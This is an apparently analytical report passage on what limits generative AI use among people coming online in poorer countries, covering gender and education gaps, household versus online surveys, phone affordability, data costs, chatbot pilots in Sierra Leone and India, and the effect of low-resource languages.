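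Women are 26% less likely than men to use mobile internet in sub-Saharan Africa and 25% less likely in South Asia, according to *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) by GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The gap tends to be two to three times as wide in rural areas as in urban ones. These figures come from a model that extrapolates from more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 countries to other countries, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026). If 40% of men in a country use mobile internet, a 26% gap means about 30% of women do. Women would then make up 43% of users and 54% of people offline.

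### How AI use varies along the same lines

Brazil has one of the most useful surveys on this point, even though 86% of its households have internet access. Between March and August 2025, interviewers questioned 24,535 people aged 10 and over in urban and rural homes. *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), from Cetic.br, the centre that produces Brazil's internet statistics, reports that 32% of internet users had used generative AI. The rate was 59% among users with higher education and 17% among those with elementary education. It ranged from 69% in class A, the richest, to 16% in classes D and E, the poorest.

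The poorest Brazilians online use AI at half the average rate. They are probably the best available stand-in for the people who would get online next.

Because AI use varies with education, newcomers to the internet could use AI less than current internet users do, even if getting online late makes no difference in itself. Suppose people with higher education use AI at Brazil's rate of 59%, everyone else uses it at 17%, and only 5% of newcomers have higher education. About 19% of newcomers would then use AI. How far this falls below the rate among current internet users depends on what share of them have higher education.

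| Today's internet users with higher education | Today's rate of AI use | Newcomers' rate relative to today's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 35% | 32% | 60% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |

The more select a group current internet users are, the more their rate of AI use overstates how many newcomers would use AI. This overestimate is therefore likely to be largest in the least connected countries, where those who see access as the main barrier expect new connections to raise AI use the most.

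Differences between men and women matter much less. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found in 2025 that 47% of men online and 37% of women online had used generative AI in the previous three months. If those rates held in the example where women are 43% of users and 54% of people offline, the share of newcomers using AI would be only about one percentage point lower than the share of current users. In Brazil, OpenAI finds that people with typically feminine names send more ChatGPT messages than people with typically masculine ones. There is little sign that getting more women online would lower the average rate of AI use by much.

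The most common reasons for using a chatbot may not apply to a farmer or market trader who gets online next year, since they are unlikely to have homework or lesson plans to write. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which studied early chatbot conversations, found that schooling was the most prominent purpose of AI use across countries, and more so in poorer ones. It also found that English was strongly overrepresented among users in Asia and Africa. In middle-income countries, IT workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use, compared with more than half in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, which had too few observations to include low-income countries.

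Newcomers who take up AI may also use it less often. In an online survey of Brazilian AI users, 20% of those with no more than elementary education used it daily or almost daily, compared with 38% of those with higher education (Cetic.br, *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso*). If newcomers follow this pattern, a forecast of the number of new users would overstate the growth in total use. The pattern between countries is the opposite, as the few ChatGPT users in low-income countries visit it unusually often.

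### Why newcomers could do better or worse than this

The Brazilian rates probably overstate how many people now offline would use AI once connected. Poor people who are online have already found a reason to pay for a connection, so they are likely to be keener on technology than equally poor people who are offline. The elementary-education group presumably also includes children still at school, who have more use for a chatbot than adults who left school early. Chatbots also work well in Portuguese, but not in many of the languages spoken in the least connected countries.

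Many mobile internet users in low- and middle-income countries keep to a few popular activities, and some do not know what else they could do online, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). A person who gets a phone to message relatives could use it only for that for years.

Who comes online next depends on which barrier is removed. A new mast in a village without a signal brings one to everyone there at once, and none of them had chosen to stay offline. Where a signal has existed for years, most of the people keenest to use the internet are already online if they can afford it. Newcomers from the coverage gap may therefore use AI at close to the rate of similar people elsewhere, while those from the usage gap may use it less. The usage gap is much larger, but many people in it can't afford a phone and may be just as interested as those who have one.

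Chatbots have also become easier to come across. WhatsApp now includes Meta AI, which a newcomer can try without finding a website or installing another app. Among the least educated Brazilians in a second online survey, slightly more had used Meta AI in WhatsApp (26%) than ChatGPT (24%). Among those with higher education, more had used ChatGPT (58%) than Meta AI in WhatsApp (48%).

For a country like the one in the first table, a reasonable first guess is that newcomers would use AI at half the rate of current internet users. Brazil's class gap directly suggests half, and its education gap suggests between half and three-quarters, before any allowance for differences in interest. At a tenth of the current rate, only 2.5% of newcomers would use AI, far below the rate among Brazil's poorest internet users. That seems too low unless chatbots barely work in the newcomers' language.

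### Household surveys and online surveys give different answers

In Ireland, 42% of internet users aged 16 and over had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. Brazil's 32% is about three-quarters of that. In the World Bank's traffic data, internet users in upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil were only about a quarter as likely to use ChatGPT as those in high-income countries. China lowers the upper-middle-income average, and the survey comparison covers only two countries. Still, the two household surveys, which count people directly, show a much smaller gap among people online than the traffic data do.

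A survey of more than 87,000 Indians in over 400 towns and 1,000 villages found that 44% of internet users use AI features, according to New Kerala's *India's Internet Users Hit 958 Million in 2025, Rural Growth Leads*. That is more than double Microsoft's connected AI share for India of 20%, but the survey counted voice search, image search and photo filters as well as chatbots (Shankar IAS Parliament's *Report on Internet Usage in India*, a summary for civil service candidates). The rate was 57% among people aged 15 to 24 and 52% among those aged 25 to 44. If these two groups made up seven in ten users, only about 20% of the rest would use AI features. Older people are overrepresented among those still offline, so this too suggests a lower rate for newcomers.

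Surveys that recruit people online produce a very different ranking. The market research company GWI surveyed more than 240,000 internet users aged 16 and over in 54 markets. Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use* reports that 97.5% of those in Kenya had used at least one AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the survey. The United Arab Emirates was next at 94.2%, followed by Indonesia at 93.6%. The rate was 71.5% in the United States and 62.8% in the United Kingdom. Capital FM's *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* puts Egypt, South Africa and Nigeria at 89% or higher.

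Online recruitment can produce such a ranking even when poorer countries use AI less. People who join survey panels have spare time and data, and are confident filling in online questionnaires. In a country where nearly everyone is online and used to web forms, they are much like other internet users, but where only a third of people are online, they are likely to be unusually educated. The example below again uses Brazil's rates of 59% and 17% for people with and without higher education. In the richer country, 40% of internet users and 45% of panel members have higher education. In the poorer one, the shares are 15% and 85%.

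| | AI use among all internet users | AI use in the online panel |
|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 34% | 36% |
| Poorer country | 23% | 53% |

People with the same education behave identically in both countries, yet the panel puts the poorer country well ahead.

Brazil provides a test because Cetic.br also ran an online survey there in August and September 2025. A polling company contacted about 16,000 panel members and 5,250 responded, according to Cetic.br's *Painel TIC*. Cetic.br weighted the answers using propensity scores, which estimate how likely each type of person is to be in the panel, so that people of less likely types count for more. It used the household survey as the reference.

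The online survey found far more AI use even after weighting. Cetic.br's *Usuários de internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada* implies that about 58% of internet users had used generative AI, compared with 32% in the household survey. The difference was greatest in the poorest classes, D and E, where the rate was 58% in the online survey and 16% in the household survey. As a result, the online survey showed almost no gap between classes.

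Other differences between the two surveys cannot easily explain the gap. The online survey left out people under 16, but even if one in ten users in the household survey were that young and none of them used AI, the rate among the rest would be only 36%. The online survey also named specific tools, which could remind people of a chatbot they had forgotten or had not thought of as AI. But 47% said they had used ChatGPT, already well above the household survey's figure for all generative AI. A few months of growth could add some points, but hardly 26. Most of the gap probably comes from who joins an online panel. Weighting can make the panel's mix of incomes and ages match the country's, but it cannot correct for differences between poor people who choose to take online surveys and other poor people.

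Kenya's 97.5% is also inflated by GWI's broad measure of AI use. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* points out that GWI counts AI summaries at the top of search results and AI running in the background of programs such as Canva and Microsoft Office.

The headline of Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, sets that figure against 8.7% in another report, which is close to Microsoft's estimate of 8% of working-age Kenyans for 2025. If both low figures measure the same thing, a rough calculation can break up the elevenfold difference:

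- About 36% of Kenyans were online on the figures behind Microsoft's estimates, so 97.5% of internet users is only 35% of the population.
- Worldwide, 4.02 billion adults use some form of AI each month, but generative AI platforms have 2.42 billion active users, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. Applying the same reduction to Kenya lowers 35% to about 21%.

The remaining gap is a factor of 2.4 (21% versus 8.7%). In Brazil, the online survey's rate was 1.8 times the household survey's. A somewhat larger effect is plausible in Kenya, where far fewer people are online, but Microsoft undercounting people who use AI only on a phone may also explain part of the gap.

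The publishers of the GWI figures suggest that AI use could be higher in countries outside the sample, because users in lower- and middle-income countries tend to use AI more often than the global average. This inference is a selection error, because Kenyans who answer online surveys are a poor guide to other Kenyan internet users and a worse one to people in Chad who have never been online.

### How to measure what newcomers do

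A direct test would follow people before and after the internet reaches them. Mobile operators cannot build every mast at once, so some villages get a signal a year or two before similar ones nearby. Researchers could interview people in both groups of villages before the first masts go up, then return after the early group has had time to get used to the internet. The newcomers' rate of AI use would be:

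newcomers' rate = extra rise in AI use / extra rise in internet use

"Extra" means the rise in villages with a mast minus the rise in villages without one. If internet use goes from 10% to 30% with a mast and from 10% to 14% without one, the extra rise is 16 percentage points. If AI use goes from 1% to 4% with a mast and from 1% to 2% without one, the extra rise is 2 points. The rate of AI use among newcomers is then 2 divided by 16, or 12.5%.

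This works only if the mast affects AI use by getting people online. A faster signal might also persuade existing internet users to try a chatbot, and the formula would then overstate AI use among newcomers. Interviewing the same people twice solves most of this problem, because researchers can separate out those who were already online. Operators also tend to build first where customers are richer, so the comparison is most reliable when a lottery decides which areas get masts first.

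The study would have to be large. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could put the estimate of the newcomers' rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%, or from roughly a tenth of the 25% in the first example to nearly all of it. With 10,000 in each group, the range narrows to roughly 10% to 15%. Differences between villages would widen both ranges. Building a mast also wouldn't show whether people who already have a signal but no phone would use AI. Testing that would require offering handsets or cheaper data to people chosen at random.

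Researchers could get a cheaper but less conclusive answer by using ordinary household surveys to ask internet users when they first went online. They could then compare AI use among recent and long-standing users of the same age, schooling and income. If recent users still used AI less, they might be less interested or might need more time, and researchers would need a later survey to tell which.

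Kenya is a good place to test this because many of its internet users are fairly new. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) describes new surveys in Kenya and Rwanda that record occupation and include the institute's first set of questions on AI, including how often people use it, for what and how well. Interviewing in Kenya had finished by June 2026, and the institute planned to publish the data later in the year. It last surveyed Kenya in 2022 and Rwanda in 2018, so researchers will be able to identify the groups where internet use has grown most and see whether internet users in those groups are less likely to use AI.

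Even a much smaller survey could settle part of the dispute over the poorest countries, where plausible estimates of AI use among people online range from 1% to 15%. Afrobarometer interviews 1,200 to 2,400 people per country face to face, in the language of their choice (*Africans increasingly online but digital safety remains low*, 2026). In a country where 32% of adults are online, 1,200 interviews would include about 380 internet users. If 10% of them used AI, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, or somewhat more because such surveys interview several people in each neighbourhood.

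## Whether cost, devices and poor connections explain low use

More than 90% of people who do not use mobile internet live within range of a mobile broadband signal. If lack of access keeps them offline, the obstacle must usually be something other than coverage, such as the price of a phone or not knowing how to use one. These obstacles are harder to distinguish from weak demand than a lack of coverage is. People in a village without a signal can't get online by mobile at any price, but someone who has coverage and no phone may be too poor to buy one or may prefer to spend the money on something else.

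### Who lives within coverage but stays offline

According to GSMA (2026), 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025, and more than 3.4 billion did not. Of those who did not, 3.1 billion lived in areas with mobile broadband coverage (the usage gap) and about 270 million lived in areas without it (the coverage gap). Around 160 million people came online in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024.

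ITU counts about 2 billion people as offline, far fewer than GSMA does, partly because ITU counts people who use the internet on someone else's phone as online. GSMA estimated that 710 million people did this in 2024, but it leaves them out of its main figure for people online.

GSMA also measures usage against the whole population, including children, so even the United States has a usage gap of 60 million people. In sub-Saharan Africa, 25% of the population used mobile internet in 2024, but 42% of adults did. About half the region's people are under 18. If mobile coverage is the same for adults and children, adults account for only about 24 of the 65 percentage points in the region's usage gap. Most of the other people in the gap are under 15, and Microsoft's AI User Share doesn't count them.

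About two-thirds of the people in the worldwide usage gap own no mobile phone. This suggests that lacking a phone is the main obstacle, but some of these people are small children, who would not have one in a rich country either.

The usage gap is widest in Africa. The figures below, from Baburajan K (2026) in *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*, are for the end of 2025. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, apart from rounding.

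| Region | Use mobile internet | Usage gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Africa | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| Western Africa | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Southern Africa | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 72% | 5% |
| Central Africa | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| All Africa | 28% | 64% | 8% |

In 2015, 41% of Africans lived without a mobile broadband signal. Over the next ten years networks reached another third of the population, but the share using mobile internet rose by only 14 percentage points, from 14% to 28%. The usage gap, which is the share of people who have a signal but don't use mobile internet, therefore grew from 45% to 64%. Much of the growth in use required new masts, and Central Africa still needs many more, but most people who gained a signal did not soon start using mobile internet.

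### The reasons people give

In 2024 GSMA interviewed more than 17,100 people face to face in 15 low- and middle-income countries. It asked adults who knew about mobile internet but had not used it in the past three months for their main reason for not using it. Affordability, mainly of handsets, came first overall, followed by literacy and digital skills. The order is the same in the 2026 edition of GSMA's report.

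The overall ranking doesn't show a large regional difference. Affordability came first among city dwellers in eight of the 15 countries (Guatemala and seven in sub-Saharan Africa). In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, people in cities and villages put literacy and digital skills first. India alone has 690 million people in the usage gap, more than a fifth of the world total. Cheaper phones would address the main complaint in Kenya or Tanzania, but not in India, which has the most people offline.

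Answers like these are a poor way to separate access from demand. "It costs too much" can mean that a person cannot raise the money, or that they could but don't think a phone is worth it. Few people give lack of relevance as their main reason, but GSMA notes that relevance affects how much people are willing to pay, and therefore whether a phone seems affordable.

GSMA's figures for Nigeria show where people drop out on the way to regular use.

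| Share of Nigerian adults who | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone | 95% | 90% |
| Know about mobile internet | 96% | 78% |
| Own a phone that can go online | 73% | 39% |
| Use mobile internet | 61% | 28% |
| Use it daily | 53% | 23% |
| Use it daily for at least three activities | 38% | 8% |

Half of the rural adults who know about mobile internet have no phone that can use it. Among those who have one, about seven in ten are online. If everyone who knew about mobile internet had a suitable phone and behaved like current owners, rural use would double to about 56%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people keenest to go online tend to buy phones first.

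The last row matters most for AI use. Only 8% of rural adults do three or more things online every day, compared with 38% in cities. New users are unlikely to make a chatbot the first or second thing they use on a phone, so many rural Nigerians could get online without using one.

### What a $30 phone would change

GSMA estimates that a $30 entry-level smartphone could be affordable for almost 1.6 billion people who live within coverage but do not use mobile internet. At $20, the number rises to about 2.2 billion.

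These are estimates of how many people could probably afford a phone, not how many would buy one. GSMA considers a device likely to be affordable when it costs between 15% and 20% of monthly GDP per person. By that rule, a $30 phone is affordable where monthly income averages at least $150 to $200. In 2024, an internet-enabled phone was already available for less than 20% of average monthly income in 57% of low- and middle-income countries, but many people in those countries were still offline.

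Phones also take up a much larger share of income for the poor than for the average person. The median entry-level device in these countries cost $54 in 2024, which was 16% of average monthly income but 48% for the poorest fifth. By the end of 2025 the figure for the poorest fifth had fallen to 44%, but it was still 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Data are much cheaper than the phone. According to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, a typical entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost 26% of monthly GDP per person in 2024, while mobile data cost about 2% of monthly income.

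GSMA's estimates of how many people cheaper smartphones would bring online are far smaller than its affordability figures. In Telco Magazine's interview *GSMA*, a representative of the association said that a $40 smartphone could bring mobile internet to 20 million more Africans, and a $30 one to as many as 50 million. Africa's usage gap is about 1 billion people, so the higher figure is about 5% of it. Many of the others are children, and many adults would still find $30 too much or have other reasons to stay offline.

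The $30 phone has also become harder to make because memory costs more. GSMA reports that phone memory cost over twice as much in early 2026 as it had two quarters before, and that its price rose by another 80–90% in the second quarter. Together, these increases made it at least 3.6 times as expensive. Demand from AI data centres is driving the rise, so the growth of AI is making the cheapest phones people could use to reach it more expensive. Because the increase did not start in poor countries, a fall in first-time phone buying there would be better evidence that price matters than most comparisons between countries.

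South Africa cut the price of cheap smartphones in April 2025 by removing a 9% excise duty on those costing less than R2,500 (about $150). GSMA's *Accelerating Smartphone Adoption Through Tax Reform* (2026) reports that monthly sales of these phones rose by 80%, from about 250,000 in March 2025 to 460,000 in February 2026, while sales of feature phones fell by 87%.

The tax cut is unlikely to have caused all of the 80% rise in sales. Removing a 9% duty lowers the price by about 8% at most, so every 1% off the price would have had to raise sales by nearly 10%. Sales had also been falling by 7.9% a month since July 2024, which implies that they started at almost half a million, so the rise did little more than return them to their earlier level. Buyers may have waited for the tax cut, making March unusually weak, and South Africa's plans to close its 2G and 3G networks gave people another reason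 to replace old phones. There was no comparison group to help separate the effect of the tax cut from these other influences.

Combined sales of cheap smartphones and feature phones fell from about 610,000 to 510,000 a month. This looks more like people switching to better phones than like many people buying their first. Switching still matters for AI because smartphones are much better suited to chatbots, but GSMA did not measure what buyers did with their phones.

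Other African governments could try the same thing. According to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026), only nine of 54 African countries charge neither special taxes nor import duties on handsets.

### Where access ends and demand begins

Whether a person who will not pay for a phone lacks access or demand depends on the price. Suppose 100 people are offline, and the number who would buy a phone is:

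buyers = 80 − 1.5 × price in dollars

If five out of 100 people buy a phone at $50, then to classify the other 95, an analyst has to pick a price that counts as affordable. Those who would buy at that price lack access, and the rest lack demand.

| Price that counts as affordable | Lack access | Lack demand |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 15 | 80 |
| $30 | 30 | 65 |
| $20 | 45 | 50 |
| Free | 75 | 20 |

Every row describes the same 95 people. An analyst who considers $40 a fair price would conclude that the main problem is demand, while one who thinks phones should be free would blame access. Only the 20 people who would refuse a free phone lack demand on any definition, and even some of them might want one after a few lessons in using it. Knowing how many people would buy at each price is more useful than arguing over whether to call the problem access or demand.

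A demand curve also combines willingness to pay with ability to pay. A farmer with $10 in savings can't buy a $50 phone, even if she expects it to earn her $100 a year. A wealthy neighbour who dislikes phones doesn't buy one either. A loan would change only the farmer's decision.

Low willingness to pay for phones also can't show that people offline have no interest in chatbots. People buy phones for calls, messages, videos and payments, and a chatbot adds only part of a phone's value. Someone may consider AI worth $2 a month, far too little to justify buying a phone, but still use it every day after buying one for other reasons.

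### A Kenyan experiment that varied the price

Economists faced a similar question about electricity in Kenya. The grid had expanded quickly, and most households lived close enough to a power line to connect, but few rural households had done so, like people in the usage gap who live within reach of a network they don't use. A connection cost $398, which for most rural households was at least 40% of annual income per person. Low take-up could mean that people wanted power but could not afford it, or that they did not value it highly.

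Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, tested how price affects take-up of electricity connections. They offered connections at randomly assigned prices in 150 rural Kenyan communities, so differences in take-up between the groups could be attributed to price. The sample was 2,289 unconnected households, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Subsidies on the Demand for Electrification in Rural Kenya*.

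Only 1% of households connected at the full price. Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the fieldwork, reports that take-up was 5 percentage points higher with a small subsidy and 21 points higher with a medium one. Lee and colleagues stress that cutting the price by 57%, to about $171, raised take-up by fewer than 25 points, far less than policymakers had expected.

Lee and colleagues also measured what households gained from connecting, which a count of new connections would not show. The households used very little electricity, and surveys about 16 and 32 months after they connected found no meaningful changes in their economic situation, health or children's test scores. The researchers estimated that the benefit to households was only about a fifth of the construction cost.

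Demand may still have been higher than it looked. The discounts were temporary, so households that valued electricity but could not raise the money in time were counted as unwilling to pay. Red tape and an unreliable grid also made a connection less attractive. And $171 was still about two months' income or more for most people, so although the experiment's design can be applied to a $30 phone, its figures cannot.

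A similar experiment on AI would offer phones at randomly chosen prices and let half the people at each price pay in instalments. Suppose 5% buy a $50 phone for cash, but 30% buy it when they can spread the same $50 over a year. The extra 25% wanted the phone at full price but lacked the cash, which is a clear access barrier whatever price counts as affordable. Researchers would interview the owners six months and a year later to find out how many use a chatbot.

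Instalment plans already exist on a large scale. Since 2020 the Kenyan operator Safaricom has financed more than 2 million smartphones, with payments from about $0.15 a day, Baburajan K reports. That is about $55 a year, roughly the price of an entry-level phone. A Rwandan programme combining subsidies with financing distributed more than 100,000 devices in three months. Many people will take a phone on these terms, but distribution figures do not measure use, and without a comparison group that did not get the offer, we cannot tell how many people would have bought a phone anyway.

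### Online with a slow, shared or old phone

Poor access can also hold back AI use among people who are online. In Africa, 48% of mobile internet users still had a 3G smartphone or a feature phone at the end of 2025. Average mobile download speeds are above 120 megabits per second in high-income countries but below 30 in the least developed countries. GSMA finds that people who borrow a phone do fewer things online each day than people who own one.

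When GSMA asked internet users what stopped them from using the internet more, they most often named safety concerns, cost (mainly of data) and a slow or unreliable connection. In rural Ethiopia, the third most common answer was that the internet drains the battery, which is a serious problem for people who have to walk to a shop and pay to charge a phone.

By a rough calculation, old phones could cut AI use among African mobile internet users by at most about half. Suppose those with a 4G or 5G phone, 52% of the total, used AI at the same rate as internet users in rich countries, about 30%, and those with older phones didn't use it at all. About 16% of African mobile internet users would then use AI. Internet users in rich countries are probably three to ten times as likely to use AI as those in low-income countries, so other causes must account for much of the gap. The real effect of old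 phones is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, because people who own them also tend to be poorer and less educated.

A text chatbot needs very little data. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot's answers with web search results for the same questions in Sierra Leone. The average answer took 0.80 kilobytes and the average web page 2,499 kilobytes, more than 3,000 times as much. Twenty answers a day for a month would use about half a megabyte, or about a fifth of the average web page.

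The comparison somewhat favors the chatbot, because the researchers counted only the bytes in its text but measured all the traffic needed to load the web page. Addressing and encryption add data to each message. Even if they made each answer ten times as large, a web page would still use about 300 times as much data.

At Sierra Leone's price of $1.01 per gigabyte, the data for 1,000 text chatbot answers costs less than a tenth of a US cent, compared with $2.41 for 1,000 web pages. So the price of data does little to explain low use of these chatbots among people who already pay for a connection. It matters more for images, video and voice, and for downloading an app.

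Someone must also pay for the computing. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the chatbot's full cost per 1,000 answers at $30.70 in early 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024, nearly all of it for the AI model. Users of a free service don't pay for this directly, but subscribers do. According to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), a report on an earlier pilot of the same chatbot, the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus equalled 52% of monthly GDP per person in Sierra Leone. Most people there can realistically use only the free versions.

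### What teachers in Sierra Leone did with a free chatbot

Björkegren and colleagues also studied a pilot that lowered several barriers at once. It gave teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone one to several hours of training and a free chatbot that appeared as a contact in WhatsApp. The chatbot passed their messages to an OpenAI model and returned the answers. The pilot's developers chose WhatsApp because teachers already knew it and because it works better on a weak signal than a website or a separate app.

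The country is one of the world's poorest, and in 2020 only 34% of its secondary schools and 6% of its primary schools had electricity. Even so, 469 teachers sent the chatbot 40,350 queries over 17 months. In a smaller group that also answered surveys, 53% used the chatbot at least once every 30 days on average, while 25% said they used web search for teaching at least once a month. Four in ten had lent other teachers their phone to use the chatbot.

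However, the share of teachers who were active fell from about 70% in their first month to about 25% by their seventeenth, though the later figure comes from the earliest group to join. The median teacher used the chatbot on about one day a month and sent three queries. The most active tenth used it on about five days or more.

The count of 469 users also leaves out anyone who never sent a successful query after the day of the training. With them included, there were 529 users. If those 60 people were counted as inactive throughout, the rates would fall to about 62% in the first month and 22% in the last.

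A long-term rate of 22–25% is still high for such a poor country. Plausible estimates for all internet users in low-income countries range from 1% to 15%. Teachers should be well above that average because they are educated and constantly need information, and those in this study also spoke English. The study is good evidence of latent demand among people like them, but weaker evidence about farmers or market traders.

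The study also cannot show which barrier mattered most, because every teacher got the same free service, training and app. When asked why they used the chatbot instead of web search, 85% of teachers said it gave a useful answer right away, and 65% said it worked better with their internet connection. Data use and convenience both seem to have mattered, but only a study that changed one at a time could separate their effects.

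### Free subscriptions in India

The largest recent price cuts for AI have been in India. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced the ChatGPT Go plan there for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. From 4 November it offered a free year to people who signed up, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). Competitors made similar offers. Customers of the mobile operator Airtel could get the search chatbot Perplexity Pro, and students could get a year of Google's AI Pro plan.

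Despite its scale, OpenAI's offer of a free year of ChatGPT Go in India is a poor test of whether price keeps people from using AI for the first time, because ChatGPT already had a free version. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4* explains that Go mainly raises the limits on how much a person can do. The offer therefore made heavier use cheaper but did nothing for people without a phone or connection. According to My Mobile India, users also had to add a credit card or an account with UPI, India's instant payment system, which put the offer out of reach for some of the poorest.

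Indians have readily tried free chatbots but seldom paid for them. Outlook Respawn, citing the analytics company Appfigures, reports more than 29 million downloads of the ChatGPT app in India in the 90 days before August 2025, but only about $3.6 million in purchases through the app, or about 12 cents per download. Neither figure measures lasting use, since a person can download an app and open it only once.

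The free year renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). The first subscribers reached that point in November 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how many renewed. Renewal figures alone would be hard to interpret, because some people will keep paying only because they forgot to cancel, and others will cancel but keep using the free version. The most informative figure would be how often people who cancelled still use ChatGPT a few months later.

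OpenAI has also tried a lower price. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that the company offers some users three months at 99 rupees a month if they start to cancel and give cost as the reason. If OpenAI chose at random who gets the discount, it could measure how many more users stay when the price is cut by three-quarters. That would be like the Kenyan experiment, but only with people who already use ChatGPT.

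### Chatbots by WhatsApp, voice and text message

The Brazilian figures for Meta AI suggest that putting an assistant inside WhatsApp helps less educated people try one, but the figures do not show how many kept using it.

People can also lose access to AI through another company's app. ChatGPT was due to stop working on WhatsApp in January 2026, according to *ChatGPT Go free subscription being rolled out to Indian users*, an article by the electronics retailer Croma. The change created a natural test of how much convenience matters. Having to use ChatGPT's own app was a small barrier if most of its WhatsApp users switched, and a large one if most stopped using AI. Only OpenAI and Meta have the data to determine which happened.

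A lack of literacy and digital skills is the second most common barrier in GSMA's survey. *$3.5-trillion hides in digital divide* (Russo, 2026) describes research in which GSMA's analysts and the Chinese company Huawei argue that voice assistants could make digital services easier for people who read or type with difficulty. This is plausible, but the argument comes without figures on use.

Speech also needs more data than text. At 16 kilobits per second, a common rate for compressed speech, a 30-second answer takes about 60 kilobytes. That is 75 times as much as an average text answer in Sierra Leone, but only a fortieth of a web page. Data costs would rarely rule out a voice assistant, but speech would need a steadier connection than a text chat.

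Text messages would reach the most people, because they work on the simplest phones and need no internet connection. But long messages must be split into parts of about 150 characters, so an answer of average length in Sierra Leone would take six parts. If each part cost one US cent, the answer would cost as much as the data for about 25 web pages. Unless an operator or donor paid for the messages, people with the cheapest phones would pay the most per answer.

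## Why people who are online do not use AI

Many internet users in poor countries have a phone that can run a text chatbot and can afford the data, but do not use chatbots. A trader in northern Nigeria might never have heard of ChatGPT, might have tried it in Hausa and got poor answers, or might have nothing to ask it. In usage data, all three cases look like weak demand, but a better Hausa model would win back a trader who got poor answers and would not help one who has nothing to ask.

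Researchers have tested language more directly than any other explanation. They have measured how awareness, skills and jobs differ between countries, but not how much those differences reduce AI use. There is even less evidence for claims about trust and a lack of suitable products.

### Languages with little text to learn from

Chatbots learn from text, and nearly half of web content is in English. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little or no web content. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shortage of text lowers AI use. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mainly by how much text is available online, and classified each country by its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

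Much of that gap has other causes, because low-resource countries are also poorer and less connected. The researchers therefore adjusted for GDP per person, access to electricity, internet penetration and age structure. In their main method, they first estimated the probability *p* that a country with given characteristics would have a low-resource language. They then gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled low-resource ones. The standard weight is:

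weight = p / (1 − p)

A comparison country with a *p* of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, while one with a *p* of 0.2 gets 0.25. Poorer, less connected countries therefore count for much more than Germany or Japan.

After this adjustment, the gap shrinks from 11.4 points to 2.1. Closing it would raise AI use in low-resource countries from 10.0% to 12.1%, an increase of about a fifth, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38%. Other methods give similar estimates:

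| Method | Estimated gap in AI User Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −1.9 points | −3.77 to 0.01 |
| Weighting only | −2.3 points | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting combined with regression on the outcome | −1.7 points | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Weighted model for percentages (main method) | −2.1 points | −3.76 to −0.38 |

Two of the four intervals only just include zero. The agreement between the methods is also weaker support than it looks, because they all use the same countries, labels and estimates of AI use.

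The comparison group is effectively small. Most of the 147 economies are in it, but few closely resemble the low-resource countries, so a handful carry most of the weight. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size in this study is 21.1 countries, so an error in one heavily weighted country could noticeably change the result. Unequal weights reduce this number. It is 10 for ten equally weighted countries, but 3.6 if one has a weight of 9 and the others each have a weight of 1.

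Some of the study's language labels are odd. The researchers had an AI model identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook. The study labels Kenya, Nigeria, Chad and Mali high-resource, presumably because English or French is an official language, although most people there speak something else at home. It labels Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource, although English is an official language in Ghana and French is in Côte d'Ivoire. Indonesia is also labelled low-resource, even though the study lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language.

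These mistakes do not necessarily exaggerate the language effect. Putting Chad and Mali in the comparison group lowers its average use and makes the gap look smaller. Microsoft also gives Ghana and Nigeria the same pooled regional figure for AI use, so comparing them would show no language effect even if one exists. Misra, Zamir and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects. However, they did not adjust for schooling or occupation. If low-resource countries have less schooling than others with the same income, the estimated language effect includes some of the effect of education. They also measure AI use with Microsoft's own AI User Share, which is least reliable in poor countries where people mostly use phones.

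Language probably lowers AI use, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In a country where half the population is online, a reduction of 2.1 percentage points across the whole population would be about four points among internet users. AI use among internet users is roughly 12 to 24 points higher in rich countries than in poorly connected lower-middle-income countries, so language would account for between a sixth and a third of that gap.

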